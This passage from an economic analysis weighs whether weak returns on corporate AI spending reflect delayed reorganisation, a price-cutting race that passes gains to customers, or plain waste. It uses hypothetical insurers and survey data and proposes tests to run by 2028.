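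But productivity eventually rises only for companies that reorganise, and most respondents to McKinsey's survey said their organisation hadn't fundamentally redesigned its workflows. An insurer that has only bought licences won't get that rise by waiting. The tools also change much faster than electric motors did. Ulrich said that consulting tools Mastercard had built about a year earlier were now "quaint", and the company was rebuilding them. If every redesign goes out of date within a year or two, a company may remain in the early period of lower productivity without reaching the later gains.

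In a race, AI produces real gains, but they go to customers. This happened to the two imaginary insurers whose profits each fell from 10 to 6, though both were right to adopt. The German firms that cut their prices after learning how many competitors used AI behaved as we would expect in a race. A race would also explain why finance chiefs reported a larger rise in output than in revenue. If a firm does 5% more work per person and its prices fall by 5%, revenue per worker hardly changes. Baslandze and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to delay, but their figures fit falling prices equally well.

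Barwick and colleagues found that AI enlarged the market on the Chinese platform instead of only moving sales from one seller to another. Better product pages helped shoppers find things they wouldn't otherwise have bought. Quicker claims handling seems less likely to make people buy more insurance, so a zero-sum race is more plausible among insurers than among small online shops.

Waste is the simplest explanation, and it clearly fits some of the spending. Peck heard of one personnel executive who had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what it had achieved. Mark Ma writes in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) that managers' optimism about AI has no measurable link to their company's productivity. But waste can't explain everything, because programmers did become more productive and only the output of finished software lagged. Waste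 also doesn't prove that executives acted out of fear, since calm and frightened executives alike can buy good or bad products.

Profits so far aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right. For example, three insurers might each have earned 10 a year before AI and now spend 3 a year on it. The first is redesigning its claims process and will gain 5 a year from 2028. The second has already cut its costs by 5 a year, but its rivals have done the same and premiums have fallen to match. The third has gained nothing from AI and never will. All three report a profit of 7, and each chief executive can tell the board that the returns will come.

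| Explanation | What should happen by the end of 2028 | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay | Companies that redesigned their work earliest pull ahead in sales per employee, then in profit | They do no better than companies that only bought licences |
| Race | Costs and prices fall together, profits stay flat, and companies without AI lose customers | Companies without AI keep their customers and their margins |
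| Waste | Costs don't fall, companies cancel projects, and those without AI do no worse | Output per worker rises across whole industries |

The finance chiefs forecast a 1.8% rise in revenue per worker for 2026, and asking them the same questions in early 2027 could test that. Yotzov and colleagues plan to run their surveys twice a year, and the three-year forecast of 1.4% can be checked around the end of 2028. If executives keep postponing the same gain, it becomes more likely that the spending was wasted. But a large company's plans may run past 2028. Caillat said AXA expects AI to be worth €500 million to €700 million a year before tax by 2029, so spending that eventually pays off could still look like a failure in 2028.

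Boards may replace executives before their AI projects have had time to pay off. Jeff Christian, who runs an executive recruitment firm, told Peck that some companies were replacing 20 to 30% of their leadership teams because those executives couldn't make the change to AI. Christian earns fees from finding replacements and named no companies. If he is right, some executives are now losing their jobs over AI, but this began long after their companies started buying it. The replacements would also make it harder to tell whether the projects worked, since new executives have good reason to cancel their predecessors' projects whether or not they were about to pay off.

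Telling a race from waste is the hardest part, because researchers need to compare companies that invested in AI with similar ones that didn't. In the finance chiefs' survey, 59% of firms had invested in AI by the end of 2025, and 85% planned to do so in 2026. The few that still have no AI in 2028 will probably be unusual in other ways. A quarry's or a family restaurant's profits, for example, will be a poor guide to how a bank would have done if it had waited.
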